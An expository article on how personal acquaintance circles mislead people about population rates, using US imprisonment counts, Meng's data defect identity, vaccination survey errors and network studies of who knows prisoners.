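# Personal experience as evidence about population rates: sampling bias and the case of imprisonment

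## Personal samples, population rates and the ways of counting prisoners

A personal sample is the set of people someone knows or has met, when that person treats them as evidence about a wider population. Most people rely on such samples to judge how common divorce, unemployment or a disease is, and statisticians, psychologists and philosophers have studied how this habit misleads. Imprisonment in the United States is a useful test case because the government counts prisoners every year, so anyone can compare their impression with the count. In a US survey of the late 1990s, respondents knew an average of one man in prison, but 70% knew none.

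The two findings fit together only if the other 30% knew, on average, more than three such men each. Respondents who judged the country by their own circle would have tended to underestimate how common imprisonment was if they were in the larger group, and to overestimate it if they were in the smaller one. They could have made these errors even if they were right about everyone they knew. Explaining the errors requires a few statistical terms and a definition of "the rate of imprisonment", since the phrase covers several quantities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

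### Samples, populations and two kinds of error

A *population* is the whole group that a claim is about, such as all adults living in the United States at the end of 2023. A *sample* is the part of the population that someone has observed, such as the adults in one person's phone contacts. The *population rate*, or base rate, is the share of a defined population that has some trait. For example, *Correctional Populations in the United States, 2023* (Gann and Kaeble, 2025) puts the share of US adults in prison or jail at 700 per 100,000. A *random sample*, in its simplest form, gives every member of the population the same chance of selection, as a lottery over a complete list of residents would. A *selection effect* is a distortion that occurs because some cases are more likely than others to be observed. For example, someone who meets new people only at the office will not meet anyone who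 is in prison that day.

An imprisonment rate depends on the population it is defined for. Louisiana's prisons held 893 people per 100,000 in 2012 and Maine's held 145, so a resident of either state who judged the other by an accurate sense of their own would have been far off. In the middle of 2024, local jails held 566 of every 100,000 Black residents and 149 of every 100,000 white residents. A national rate is an average over groups like these, and few people live in a community that matches it.

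The rate in a random sample will usually differ from the population rate. This *sampling error* shrinks as the sample grows. If the population rate is p and the sample contains n people, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, 0.7% of adults are in prison or jail, so a random sample of 1,000 adults would contain seven such people on average. The standard error would be about 0.26 percentage points, more than a third of the rate itself. With 100,000 adults, it falls to about 0.026 points. Small samples are nearly useless for estimating rates this low, since a random sample of 100 adults would contain nobody in prison or jail about half the time.

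*Selection bias* is the error that a selection effect produces, and a bigger sample does not reduce it. Suppose some way of meeting people reaches those in prison or jail half as readily as it reaches everyone else. The observed share will then settle near 0.35% rather than 0.7%, and more meetings will only make that wrong figure more precise. So a person who says "I have known hundreds of people, and not one of them went to prison" has addressed the worry about sampling error but not the one about selection.

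Official jail statistics illustrate ordinary sampling error. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the statistical agency of the US Department of Justice, counts prisoners from the records of every state and the federal prison system, but in most years it surveys only a sample of local jails. From that sample, Gann and Kaeble estimated that 664,200 people were in jail in mid-2023, 1,100 more than the year before. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true number may not have risen. The agency can remove this error by surveying every jail, as it did in 2019 and 2024. If its sample had come only from big-city jails, adding more of them would not have removed the bias, because rural jails would still have been left out.

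### Prison and jail

Everyday speech uses *prison* and *jail* interchangeably. In the United States, a *prison* is a long-term facility run by a state or the federal government, typically for people with sentences of more than one year. A *jail* is usually run by a county or city and holds people whose cases are undecided, along with people serving short sentences, usually of a year or less. Six states (Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont) each run a single combined system, and BJS counts everyone held in these systems as a prisoner.

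Prison and jail counts overlap somewhat even in the other 44 states, because the headline count of prisoners is based on legal authority rather than location. Someone held in a county jail for a state prison system is still counted as a state prisoner. Adding the 1,254,200 prisoners at the end of 2023 to the 664,200 people in jail would therefore count some people twice. Gann and Kaeble removed the duplicates and counted 1,852,900 people behind bars, about 65,000 fewer than the plain sum.

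Two easily confused official rates rest on this distinction. The *imprisonment rate* is the number of state and federal prisoners with sentences of more than one year per 100,000 residents. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) gave it as 360 at the end of 2023. The *incarceration rate* counts people in both prisons and jails, and for adults it was 700 at the same date, almost twice as high. Adding people in jail and prisoners without a sentence of more than one year raises the figure from 360 to 550 per 100,000 residents of all ages. Leaving children out of the population then raises it to 700.

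### Stock, flow, past imprisonment and lifetime risk

"How many people go to prison?" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify a period of time. The *stock* is the number of people in prison on a given day, while the *flow* is the number who enter or leave over a period such as a year. The main national figures for both come from Mueller and Kluckow, Gann and Kaeble, and, for jails, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Jail Inmates in 2024* (2026).

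| Measure | Kind | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in state and federal prisons | Stock | 1,254,200 | End of 2023 |
| Imprisonment rate | Stock | 360 sentenced prisoners per 100,000 residents | End of 2023 |
| Incarceration rate, prisons and jails | Stock | 700 per 100,000 adults | End of 2023 |
| Admissions to prison | Flow | 472,300 | 2023 |
| Average number of people in jail | Stock | 667,700 | 2024 |
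| Admissions to jail | Flow | 7.9 million | Year from July 1, 2023 |

Prisons held more than two and a half times as many people as they admitted in a year. Jails admitted about twelve times as many as they held, because most stays in jail are short. Prisons held many more people than jails, but jails had nearly seventeen times as many admissions. Each admission is counted separately, so a man who enters jail four times in a year adds four to the 7.9 million. Prison admissions likewise include people who return for breaking the conditions of their release.

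Neither stock nor flow gives the share of living adults who have ever been in prison. The daily count omits former prisoners, and a total of past releases would count many of them several times. Shannon, Uggen and colleagues (2017), in *The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records*, estimated the number of such adults with life tables, which demographers use to follow a group as its members die or drop out. They started with everyone who left prison in each year from 1948 onward. From each year's group they subtracted the estimated number who returned to prison, since those people appear again in later counts, and then the estimated number who died or were deported. This left 4.9 million former prisoners in 2010. Adding the 2.4 million people then in prison or on parole (supervised release after a prison term) brought the total to 7.3 million.

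That was 3.1% of all adults, up from just under 1% in 1980. The share was 5.6% among men and 15% among Black men. Shannon and colleagues made the same calculation for felony convictions. American law generally punishes felonies with more than a year in prison, although many people convicted of them serve their sentences in jail or on probation and never go to prison. By 2010, 8.1% of adults had a felony conviction, as did 12.8% of men and 33% of Black men.

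These estimates come from a model, and they depend most on the assumed rate of return to prison. The more often the same people return, the fewer distinct people a given number of releases represents. Shannon and colleagues assumed that 41% return within three years and 59% within ten. Most long-term studies have found lower rates, so this assumption is more likely to make their totals too low than too high. An earlier estimate for 2001, which used another method, also put the share of adults with prison experience at 3%, and the share of Black men at 17%. This agreement supports the rough size of the figure more than its decimal places.

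The fourth quantity is *lifetime risk*, the share of people born in a given period who will go to prison at least once before they die. Nobody can observe it for people who are still young, but researchers can estimate it by calculating what would happen to people who lived their whole lives under a recent year's admission rates for each age. Alexander Roehrkasse and Christopher Wildeman, sociologists at Butler and Duke universities, did this with data up to 2016. They estimated that one man in 11 and one woman in 49 would go to prison, according to Butler University's *Lifetime risk of imprisonment remains high and starkly unequal*. The risk was about one in six for Black men and nearly one in two for American Indian and Alaska Native men, whose risk researchers had not measured before.

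A lifetime risk of this kind is a projection that changes with admission rates. Roehrkasse and Wildeman estimated that the risk for Black men peaked at nearly one in two in the early 2000s, then fell to one in six. *Years of life lost to prison* gives a figure of one in three for 2001, so the estimated peak depends a good deal on data and method, though both figures are far above the one for 2016.

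The other approach is to follow actual birth cohorts and project only the rest of their lives. The sociologists Robey, Massoglia and Light used it to estimate that one in three Black men born in 1981 will have gone to prison at some point, compared with fewer than one in five of those born in 2001. The share of 25-year-old Black men who had been to prison, which requires no projection, fell from 17% in 2009 to 12% in 2019, according to UW–Madison's *Incarceration rates, falling in every US state, drive significant shifts in risk*.

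Men's lifetime risk of imprisonment, about 9% or one in 11, is well above the 5.6% of living men who had been to prison by 2010. Both figures can be correct, because living men include young men who will go to prison but have not yet, and old men who were in their twenties when American prisons held far fewer people.

Each of these measures can also be calculated for jail, and the numbers are even larger. Using data from 2008 to 2017, *The cumulative risk of jail incarceration* estimates that over 13% of men in New York City have been in jail by age 38. The share is 27% for Black men and 3% for white men. It is 20% in the city's poorer ZIP codes and 10% in the rest.

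### Right about one measure, wrong about another

The intuition that hardly anyone goes to prison is defensible if it refers to the number of people in prison at any one time, which is 360 per 100,000, or about one resident in 280. It also holds for yearly admissions, since 472,300 admissions in a country of some 336 million people come to about 140 per 100,000. It is wrong over men's lifetimes, because one man in 11 goes to prison at some point, and it is badly wrong for some groups.

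The often repeated claim that one in three Black men goes to prison matches the estimated lifetime risk for those born in 1981, but not for those born in 2001. It was never true of the share of living Black men who had been to prison, which was 15% in 2010. One in three did have a felony conviction by that year, so a person could easily mistake that figure for confirmation of the claim about prison.

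The number of people in prison and the number who have ever been there can also follow different trends. The imprisonment rate fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2023, from 479 to 360, despite a slight rise in the last year. But releasing a prisoner doesn't reduce the number of people who have ever been in prison, so someone who still meets former prisoners as often as before has learned little about whether the prison population is falling.

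The mismatch matters most when a person checks a personal sample against an official figure. Suppose a woman knows 300 adults and can name nine, or 3%, who have ever been to prison. This is evidence about the share of adults ever imprisoned, which Shannon and colleagues put at 3.1%, so her circle is almost exactly typical. If she instead compares her 3% with the imprisonment rate of 0.36%, she will conclude that her circle has more than eight times the national level, and may start looking for reasons.

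## How selection shifts the rate a person observes

The woman who knows nine former prisoners can compare her 3% with the national share only if she was as likely to get to know any given former prisoner as any other person. If she was half as likely, the rate in the population her circle comes from is nearer 6%, and the match with the national figure is a coincidence.

### A town of 1,000 adults

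In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 have been to prison, so the true rate is 10%. An accountant there knows 360 (40%) of the adults who have never been to prison and 15 (15%) of those who have. The rate she observes is 15 out of 375, or 4%, even though she knows correctly which of those 375 people have been to prison.

To get a general formula, let Y equal 1 for each adult who has been to prison and 0 for everyone else. Let π be the *meeting probability*, the chance that a given adult ends up among the people she knows. The number of former prisoners she can expect to know is the sum of π × Y over the whole town, and the number of people she can expect to know is the sum of π. Her observed rate should therefore be close to the mean of πY divided by the mean of π. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so the mean of πY equals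 the mean of π times the true rate, plus the covariance. Dividing by the mean of π gives:

expected observed rate ≈ true rate + Cov(π, Y) / mean of π

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of two averages, but the difference is tiny when someone knows hundreds of people. For the accountant, the mean meeting probability is 0.375 and the mean of πY is 0.015. The covariance is 0.015 − 0.375 × 0.1 = −0.0225, and dividing by 0.375 gives −0.06. Adding this to the population rate of 10% gives 4%, the rate she observes.

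Selection can also make the observed rate too high. A barber whose shop is next to the parole office knows 60% of the town's former prisoners and 20% of everyone else, so 60 of the 240 people he knows are former prisoners. His covariance is +0.036, his mean meeting probability is 0.24, and his observed rate is 25%. The two of them could disagree about crime even if both are right about everyone they know.

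With only two groups, selection multiplies the true odds by the ratio of the two meeting probabilities. The true odds in the town are 1 to 9. The accountant's ratio is 0.15/0.40, or three eighths, which gives observed odds of 1 to 24. The barber's ratio is 3, which gives observed odds of 1 to 3. When a trait is rare, odds and rates are almost the same, so a person who is a tenth as likely to meet any given prisoner as any given non-prisoner will see about a tenth of the true rate.

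Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer surveys. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, points out that the bias disappears if everybody is equally likely to respond, or if the probabilities vary but are unrelated to the trait. The accountant may know nearly everyone on her own street and hardly anyone across the river, but this doesn't bias the rate she observes if former prisoners make up the same share of both places.

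Bethlehem adds that the bias grows as the average response probability falls. This is true if the spread of the probabilities stays fixed, but not if they all fall by the same proportion. For example, an accountant who knew 4% of one group and 1.5% of the other would still expect to see a rate of 4%. A low response rate mainly raises the largest possible bias. About 170,000 of some 12.8 million adults filled in a Dutch web survey in 2006, and Bethlehem calculates that its largest possible bias was more than ten times that of an official survey with a 60% response rate.

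Social networks produce the same distortion without any survey. On Twitter, a user's posts reach as many feeds as the user has followers, so the number of followers replaces the meeting probability. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, derived the matching formula and examined 1,153 popular hashtags. In their data, 3.1% of users had posted #ferguson, but the average user would have found it among 12.1% of the accounts they followed. Of the hashtags, 865 looked more common than they were. Others, such as #oscars, looked rarer, partly because the people who used them had few followers. These figures also depend on who follows whom, since an account has more influence on the impressions of someone who follows few accounts.

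### Meng's identity

The covariance formula describes what a person should expect to see. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a version that is exact for any one sample. It replaces the meeting probability with a record of what happened, R, which is 1 for each person in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The mean of R is f, the fraction of the population in the sample, and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, so the formula becomes:

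observed rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the trait. σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is √(p(1 − p)) if a share p of the population has it. The three terms represent data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as the observer is right about who has the trait. For the accountant, f is 0.375, the middle term is 1.29 and σ is 0.3, so an error of −0.06 means ρ is about −0.155.

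In a whole country, a far weaker correlation can distort the observed rate more. A person might have 600 acquaintances in a population of about 265 million adults, 0.7% of whom are in prison or jail (both groups are called *prisoners* in the rest of these calculations). The fraction sampled is about 0.0000023, so the middle term is about 665. The standard deviation is about 0.083, and the product of the two is 55.4. If the person knows no prisoners, the error is −0.007, so ρ is −0.007/55.4, or about −0.00013.

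By the usual standards of social science, that correlation is indistinguishable from zero. But it is the lowest value possible here for a sample of 600, because no sample can contain fewer than zero prisoners. Meng derives both the lower and upper limits. Even if all 600 acquaintances were prisoners, ρ would reach only about 0.018. When the sample is such a tiny fraction of the population, membership in it can't correlate strongly with anything, so a reader who judges these correlations by their absolute size will badly underrate them.

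Meng shows that even in a random sample, the correlation has a typical size of 1/√(N − 1), where N is the population size, or about 0.00006 for US adults. The correlation that leaves no prisoners in the sample is only about twice what chance typically produces, so a list of 600 people with no prisoners is weak evidence of selection. Surveys that measure how much contact with prisoners varies from person to person provide better evidence.

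### Why more acquaintances of the same kind do not help

The middle term of the identity shrinks as the sample grows, so it may seem that anyone can reduce the error by meeting more people. But the correlation usually grows at the same time. For a yes-or-no trait, Meng writes the correlation in terms of Δ, the share of people with the trait who are in the sample minus the share of people without it. Putting this into the identity simplifies it to:

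error = Δ × p(1 − p) / f

For the accountant, Δ is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. If she doubles her acquaintances in the same way, she will know 30% of former prisoners and 80% of everyone else. She then observes 30 former prisoners among 750 acquaintances, which is still 4%. The error stays at −6 points because Δ and f both double.

The same thing happens on a national scale. If someone met prisoners at a twentieth of the average rate, a figure assumed here for illustration, the rate they observed would settle near 0.035% instead of 0.7%.

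| Acquaintances | Expected prisoners, random meeting | Expected prisoners, a twentieth of the average rate | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.2 | 0.21 | 155 |
| 6,000 | 42 | 2.1 | 157 |
| 60,000 | 420 | 21 | 157 |

The last column shows what Meng calls the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose observed rate would have the same mean squared error. An older measure has the same name, but as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, it covers only the extra variance from uneven weights and leaves out selection bias. With that bias included, going from 600 acquaintances to 60,000 increases the effective sample size by about two people.

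With 60,000 acquaintances, the estimated rate would be 0.035%, with a conventional margin of error of 0.015 percentage points, and the true rate would fall well outside that range. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Adding different kinds of acquaintances can improve an estimate even when adding more of the same kind does not. If the accountant and the barber combine their lists, 75 of the 615 names are former prisoners, or 12%. That is closer to the true rate than either list alone, but only because one list gave too low a rate and the other too high.

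Meng's example is the 2016 presidential election. By a rough guess, the late polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and answering were −0.005, all those answers would estimate his support only as accurately as about 400 random ones. Meng found correlations of that size in a large election survey. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, made the same calculation for the 60,000 people in that survey's 2024 edition. The 4,222 answers from Texas estimated Trump's vote about as accurately as 19 random ones, and the 88 from Wyoming about as accurately as 17.

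Chooi's comparison makes the survey look worse because it uses answers without the final weights and includes people who never voted. When the comparison was limited to confirmed voters, the average correlation shrank from −0.0044 to −0.0030. Some correlation remained even though the organizers had chosen respondents to resemble US adults on characteristics such as gender and race.

### A test on vaccination surveys

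Election results are one of the few official totals that can be used to check a survey. Another is the count of COVID-19 vaccine doses collected by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count from January to May 2021. Delphi–Facebook drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse drew about 75,000 every two weeks. The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses in each wave, but Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

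Axios–Ipsos, the smallest survey, was the most accurate. By mid-May, it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 for Household Pulse and 17 for Delphi–Facebook. At the end of May, Delphi–Facebook's figure was 70% and the CDC's was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). The Axios–Ipsos confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two larger surveys were far too narrow to include it in most waves.

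Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were only as informative as fewer than 10 random ones. For comparison, a random sample of nine people will typically miss the true share by about 17 points when about half the population is vaccinated.

The surveys overestimated vaccination partly because of who answered. Even after weighting, the Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also mattered, but neither big survey asked about party or weighted for rural areas. Leaving out people without internet access had a small effect. Dropping the 21 such people from one Axios–Ipsos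 wave raised its estimate by half a point.

This comparison relies on the CDC's count, which may be off. A 5% error in that count would put the Facebook survey's overestimate anywhere from 14 to 20 points. A small sample also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys missed the CDC's figure too.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, agree in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but they raise the more basic objection that the data defect correlation mixes selection with false answers. A respondent who wrongly reports a vaccination adds to the error even in a random sample. Bradley and colleagues accept that their measure captures both. Personal samples have the same problem, because some acquaintances hide their past. If only 10 of the accountant's 15 former prisoners had told her about prison, she would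 have observed 2.7%, and studying whom she meets would not explain the missing 1.3 percentage points.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that they built the survey to follow trends and compare places, for which a steady bias does little harm. By early May, its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's (rank correlation 0.8). They calculate that matching its rankings that summer would have required a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people. Bradley and colleagues answer that the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

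Both sides can be right, because a bias that is similar in every state makes the national level wrong but leaves the ranking of states intact. A huge sample makes the ranking more reliable but doesn't correct the national level. Similarly, if the accountant's way of meeting people stayed the same, she might correctly notice that former prisoners were becoming more common in her town while still being wrong about how common they were.

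Similar checks in India and Germany suggest that such errors are not limited to the American surveys. In India in 2021, the larger of two vaccination surveys typically had about 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had about 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024). *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for adults under 60. In 29 of them the error was too large to be due to chance, and the median error was 9.8 points. Most of those 29 were too high, but five were too low, so the direction of the error is hard to guess in advance.

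### What "I know none" is worth as evidence

Someone who thinks "I don't know anyone in prison" usually just becomes a little surer that prison is rare, rather than working out an explicit estimate such as 4% from their acquaintances. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which their belief should change. It multiplies their prior odds between two hypotheses by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

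If a person knows 600 adults, met at random, the chance that none of them is a prisoner is about 55% (0.999^600) when the imprisonment rate is 0.1%, and about 1.5% (0.993^600) when it is 0.7%. If the person meets prisoners at a twentieth of the average rate, the chance that any given acquaintance is a prisoner falls to 0.005% or 0.035%, respectively.

| True rate | Chance of knowing none, random meeting | Chance of knowing none, a twentieth of the average rate |
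|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 97% |
| 0.7% | 1.5% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio | 37 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

If people meet at random, knowing no prisoner is strong evidence for the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should end up 97% sure that the rate is 0.1%. With selection, the same person should end up only about 54% sure, because someone with so little contact with prisoners should expect to know none at either rate.

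If someone knows exactly one prisoner among 600 people, that fact can support opposite conclusions depending on how those people came to be in the sample. If the person meets people at random, one prisoner is fewer than the 4.2 expected at a rate of 0.7%, and the observation favors 0.1% by about 5 to 1. If the person meets prisoners at a twentieth of the average rate, even one is surprising, and the observation favors 0.7% by almost 6 to 1.

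Bayesian statisticians conclude from cases like this that the likelihood must be the probability of getting the sample through the process that actually produced it, including whatever kept other people out. Philosophers who study selected evidence defend similar requirements. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a study of coronavirus antibodies in Munich, whose participants were not representative of the city and whose test results were often missing. The researchers simulated a city with a known infection rate, drew samples from it with the same distortions, and trained a neural network to estimate the true rate from a distorted sample.

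On 1,000 simulated data sets, this method gave more accurate estimates than either the raw counts or standard weighting. For the last round of the real study, it estimated an infection rate of 11.7%, compared with 11.2% from weighting. Nobody knows Munich's true rate, so the evidence that the method works better comes from the simulations, which assume that the researchers described the selection correctly.

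An observer can sometimes leave selection out of the calculation. *Design of the Millennium Villages Project Sampling Plan* (2015) gives two conditions that are sufficient together. Roughly, whether someone enters the sample must depend only on things the observer has recorded, and whatever governs entry must be unrelated to the rate in question. The accountant could meet the first condition if she knew where everyone lived and, within each neighborhood, was equally likely to know former prisoners and other residents. She could then calculate a rate for each neighborhood and combine the rates in proportion to population. Current prisoners don't meet the first condition, because prison keeps them out of the places where others would meet them.

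Weighting is the simplest correction when the meeting probabilities are known. The accountant can divide her 15 former prisoners by 0.15 and her 360 other acquaintances by 0.40, which gives 100 and 900 and recovers the true rate of 10%. But nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and Meng warns that small errors in the lowest ones can cause large errors in the result. The method also fails for someone who knows no prisoner, since zero divided by any probability is zero. The Bayesian calculation still works in that case, though it needs far more data. A person who meets prisoners at a twentieth of the average rate would have to know 12,000 adults, none of them in prison, to have evidence as strong as 600 would provide if meetings were random.

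Most people don't know whether they meet prisoners at a twentieth, half or twice the average rate, but even a suspicion of selection should change the calculation a good deal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they meet prisoners at a twentieth of the average rate, and a 90% chance that they meet people at random. Averaging over the two possibilities cuts the likelihood ratio from 37:1 to about 6:1. If the two are equally likely, the ratio falls to 1.8:1. In that case, knowing no prisoners should also raise the person's confidence that they meet prisoners at the lower rate from 50% to 76%.

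The list of acquaintances alone isn't enough to tell whether prisoners are rare or the person is just unlikely to meet them. If the true rate is 0.7% but the person is only a twentieth as likely to meet a prisoner as an average member of the population, the expected number of prisoners among 600 acquaintances is the same as if the true rate were 0.035% and meetings were random. Meng makes the same point about surveys. Everyone in the sample has R = 1, so the sample alone gives no direct information about how R relates to the trait. Telling the two explanations apart requires outside information, such as an official count of prisoners.

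## Why many people know no one in prison

Official counts of prisoners don't record who knows them. In *How Many People Do You Know in Prison?* (2006), Zheng, Salganik and Gelman studied how contact with prisoners and other groups varies from person to person. They used the late-1990s survey in which respondents knew an average of one man in prison but 70% knew none. They guessed that most readers of their statistics journal knew nobody in prison, and that most of those readers' friends didn't either.

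### The survey of 1998 and 1999

Their data came from telephone interviews with 1,370 American adults, 796 in January 1998 and 574 in January 1999. Another research team had reached them by dialing random numbers. Interviewers asked respondents how many people they knew in each of 32 groups. Twelve of the groups were first names, such as Michael and Nicole, and the rest included twins, diabetics, gun dealers, homeless people and men in state or federal prison.

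To count as known, a person had to live in the United States, and they and the respondent had to recognize each other by sight or name. The respondent also had to be able to contact them, and the two must have been in touch in person, by telephone or by mail in the past two years. This loose standard includes hundreds of people, most of them not friends.

Of the respondents, 70% knew no man in prison, while almost 3% knew ten or more. On average, respondents knew about as many people named Nicole (0.9) as men in prison, but the number of Nicoles varied much less from one respondent to another.

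### Three models of who knows whom

Zheng and colleagues compared three models, each allowing more variation between people than the last. The simplest assumes that every pair of people is equally likely to be acquainted, so the number of prisoners a person knows follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With a mean of 1, this distribution predicts that 37% of people know no prisoner (e⁻¹) and another 37% know exactly one. It also predicts that about one person in nine million knows ten or more, but about 40 of the 1,370 respondents said they did.

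In the second model, some people have more acquaintances than others, but everyone still draws them at random from the population. Someone with 1,500 acquaintances should then know twice as many prisoners as someone with 750. Zheng and colleagues estimated that Americans knew a median of about 610 people and a mean of about 750, and that 90% knew between 250 and 1,710. Variation of this size raises the predicted share of people who know no prisoner only from 37% to about 44%, so most of the gap remains.

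The third model adds what Zheng and colleagues call a *relative propensity*, which differs from person to person and from group to group. A person's expected number of acquaintances in a group becomes:

expected number known = a × b × g

Here a is the size of the person's network, b is the share of all acquaintance ties that involve the group, and g is the relative propensity, which averages 1. A woman with a g of 3 for prisoners knows three times as many of them as someone with an equally large network and a g of 1. In the second model, g is always 1, so a lawyer and a high school dropout with equally large networks should know equally many prisoners.

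A standard test of fit supports moving to the third model. If a model is right, the test statistic should be close to a number called the degrees of freedom. Across all 32 groups, the statistic was 350,000 for the random model, with about 44,000 degrees of freedom, and 160,000 for the second model, with about 42,000. The third model, which lets g vary, captured the spread of answers reasonably well, though it still predicted too few people who know exactly one member of a group.

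### How uneven the contact is

One answer per group is too little to estimate g for each person. Zheng and colleagues instead assumed that g follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, and estimated how widely it spreads. Averaging the Poisson counts over that curve gives a *negative binomial* distribution, in which:

variance = ω × mean

The multiplier ω is the *overdispersion*. When ω is 1, the distribution is the Poisson again, and when it is higher, more people know nobody in the group and more people know many. If m is the mean, the chance of knowing nobody is ω^(−m/(ω − 1)), and the chance of knowing exactly one person is that chance times m/ω.

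If people know an average of one prisoner, these formulas give an estimated 70% chance of knowing none when ω is about 6.

| Distribution with a mean of 1 | None | Exactly one | Two to nine | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links (ω = 1) | 37% | 37% | 26% | About 0.00001% |
| Negative binomial (ω = 6) | 70% | 12% | 17% | 1.8% |

The second row was fitted only to the share of people who know nobody in prison, but it also comes fairly close to the almost 3% who know ten or more. *Measuring social distance using indirectly observed network data*, by McCormick, Moussa and colleagues, remarks that someone who knows one prisoner most likely knows several. The second row is consistent with this, since about 60% of those who know any prisoner know at least two, compared with about 40% if acquaintance were random.

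The crude figure of 6 partly reflects variation in network size, because people who know more people tend to know more prisoners. Zheng and colleagues' measure of overdispersion, ω, excludes this variation because their model gives each respondent a separate network size. If network sizes vary as much as they estimated, an ω of about 5.3 is enough to produce the 70%. They plotted their estimate for prisoners without printing the number, but they name male prisoners, homeless people and American Indians as groups that some Americans are far more likely to know than others.

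In *Segregation in Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust* (2011), DiPrete, Gelman and colleagues fitted a similar model to questions in the 2006 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. They estimated an overdispersion of 3.7 for people in state or federal prison. Most first names scored between 1.2 and 1.7, but José scored 3.4 because it is common among Hispanic Americans and rare among others.

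The drop from about 5.3 to 3.7 doesn't show that contact with prisoners became more even. The 2006 interviewers asked about women as well as men in prison, and they counted as an acquaintance anyone the respondent knew by name and would stop to talk to. They also recorded answers in ranges, with "more than 10" as the highest. When Zheng and colleagues capped the high answers in their own data in a similar way, their estimates of overdispersion generally fell.

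For comparison, twins scored close to 1 in the earlier survey, because they are born into every kind of family. Diabetics and recent mothers scored between 2 and 3, American Indians scored 7.7, and homeless people scored highest.

Uneven contact could affect public opinion even if the average amount of contact stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues imagined two populations that know the same average number of American Indians, and assumed that a first acquaintance changes a person's views more than an eleventh does. In this hypothetical example, average support for the rights of indigenous people, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 where contact was even and 0.28 where it was uneven, with an overdispersion of 7.7. The same reasoning would apply to views about prisoners if acquaintance changes those views in a similar way.

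### Who knows prisoners

In the 1998 and 1999 surveys, men, nonwhite people, the young and the unmarried knew more prisoners than their network size predicted. But such characteristics explained only 11% of the variation, so age, sex and race were a poor guide to whether someone knew a prisoner. People who knew more prisoners than expected also tended to know more homeless people and more victims of homicide and rape.

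The divide is much sharper for relatives. *Racial Inequalities in Connectedness to Imprisoned Individuals in the United States* (Lee, McCormick and colleagues, 2015) used the 2006 General Social Survey to estimate that 44% of Black women, 32% of Black men, 12% of white women and 6% of white men had a family member in prison at the time. The University of Washington's *Nearly half of African-American women know someone in prison* (2015) also gives the shares of women with other ties to people in prison.

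| Someone in prison who is | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| An acquaintance | 35% | 15% |
| A family member | 44% | 12% |
| A neighbor | 22% | 4% |
| Someone they trust | 17% | 5% |

The first two figures for Black women can't both be right if "acquaintance" includes relatives, because everyone with a relative in prison would then also have an acquaintance there. The survey's design probably explains the conflict. Only 1,371 people received these questions. Half of them answered about everyone they knew, and the others about particular circles, such as family or neighbors. The two percentages therefore come from different people, and someone asked only about family may also remember a cousin they would forget if asked about everyone they knew.

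The samples were also small. Each person in the second half answered questions about only three of the four circles, so only about 510 people answered the one about family. Black women are about 6% of American adults, which suggests that roughly 33 of the 510 were Black women. A simple percentage from 33 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points. That is precise enough to show a difference between Black and white women, but not to show whether the true share for Black women is nearer 30% or 60%.

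Lee and colleagues also write that about one in four American women has a family member in prison. This doesn't follow from their other figures. If Black women are about an eighth of all women and the rest have the same rate as white women, the overall rate is about one in six. For one in four to be right, the rate among women who are neither Black nor white would have to be higher than the rate among Black women.

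Counting the prisoners each person knows gives even larger racial gaps than asking whether they know any. Black women had between 5 and 8.5 times as many prisoners in their networks as white women, depending on the type of tie, according to *Christopher Wildeman*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study. For men, the ratio ranged from 3.6 to 10.3.

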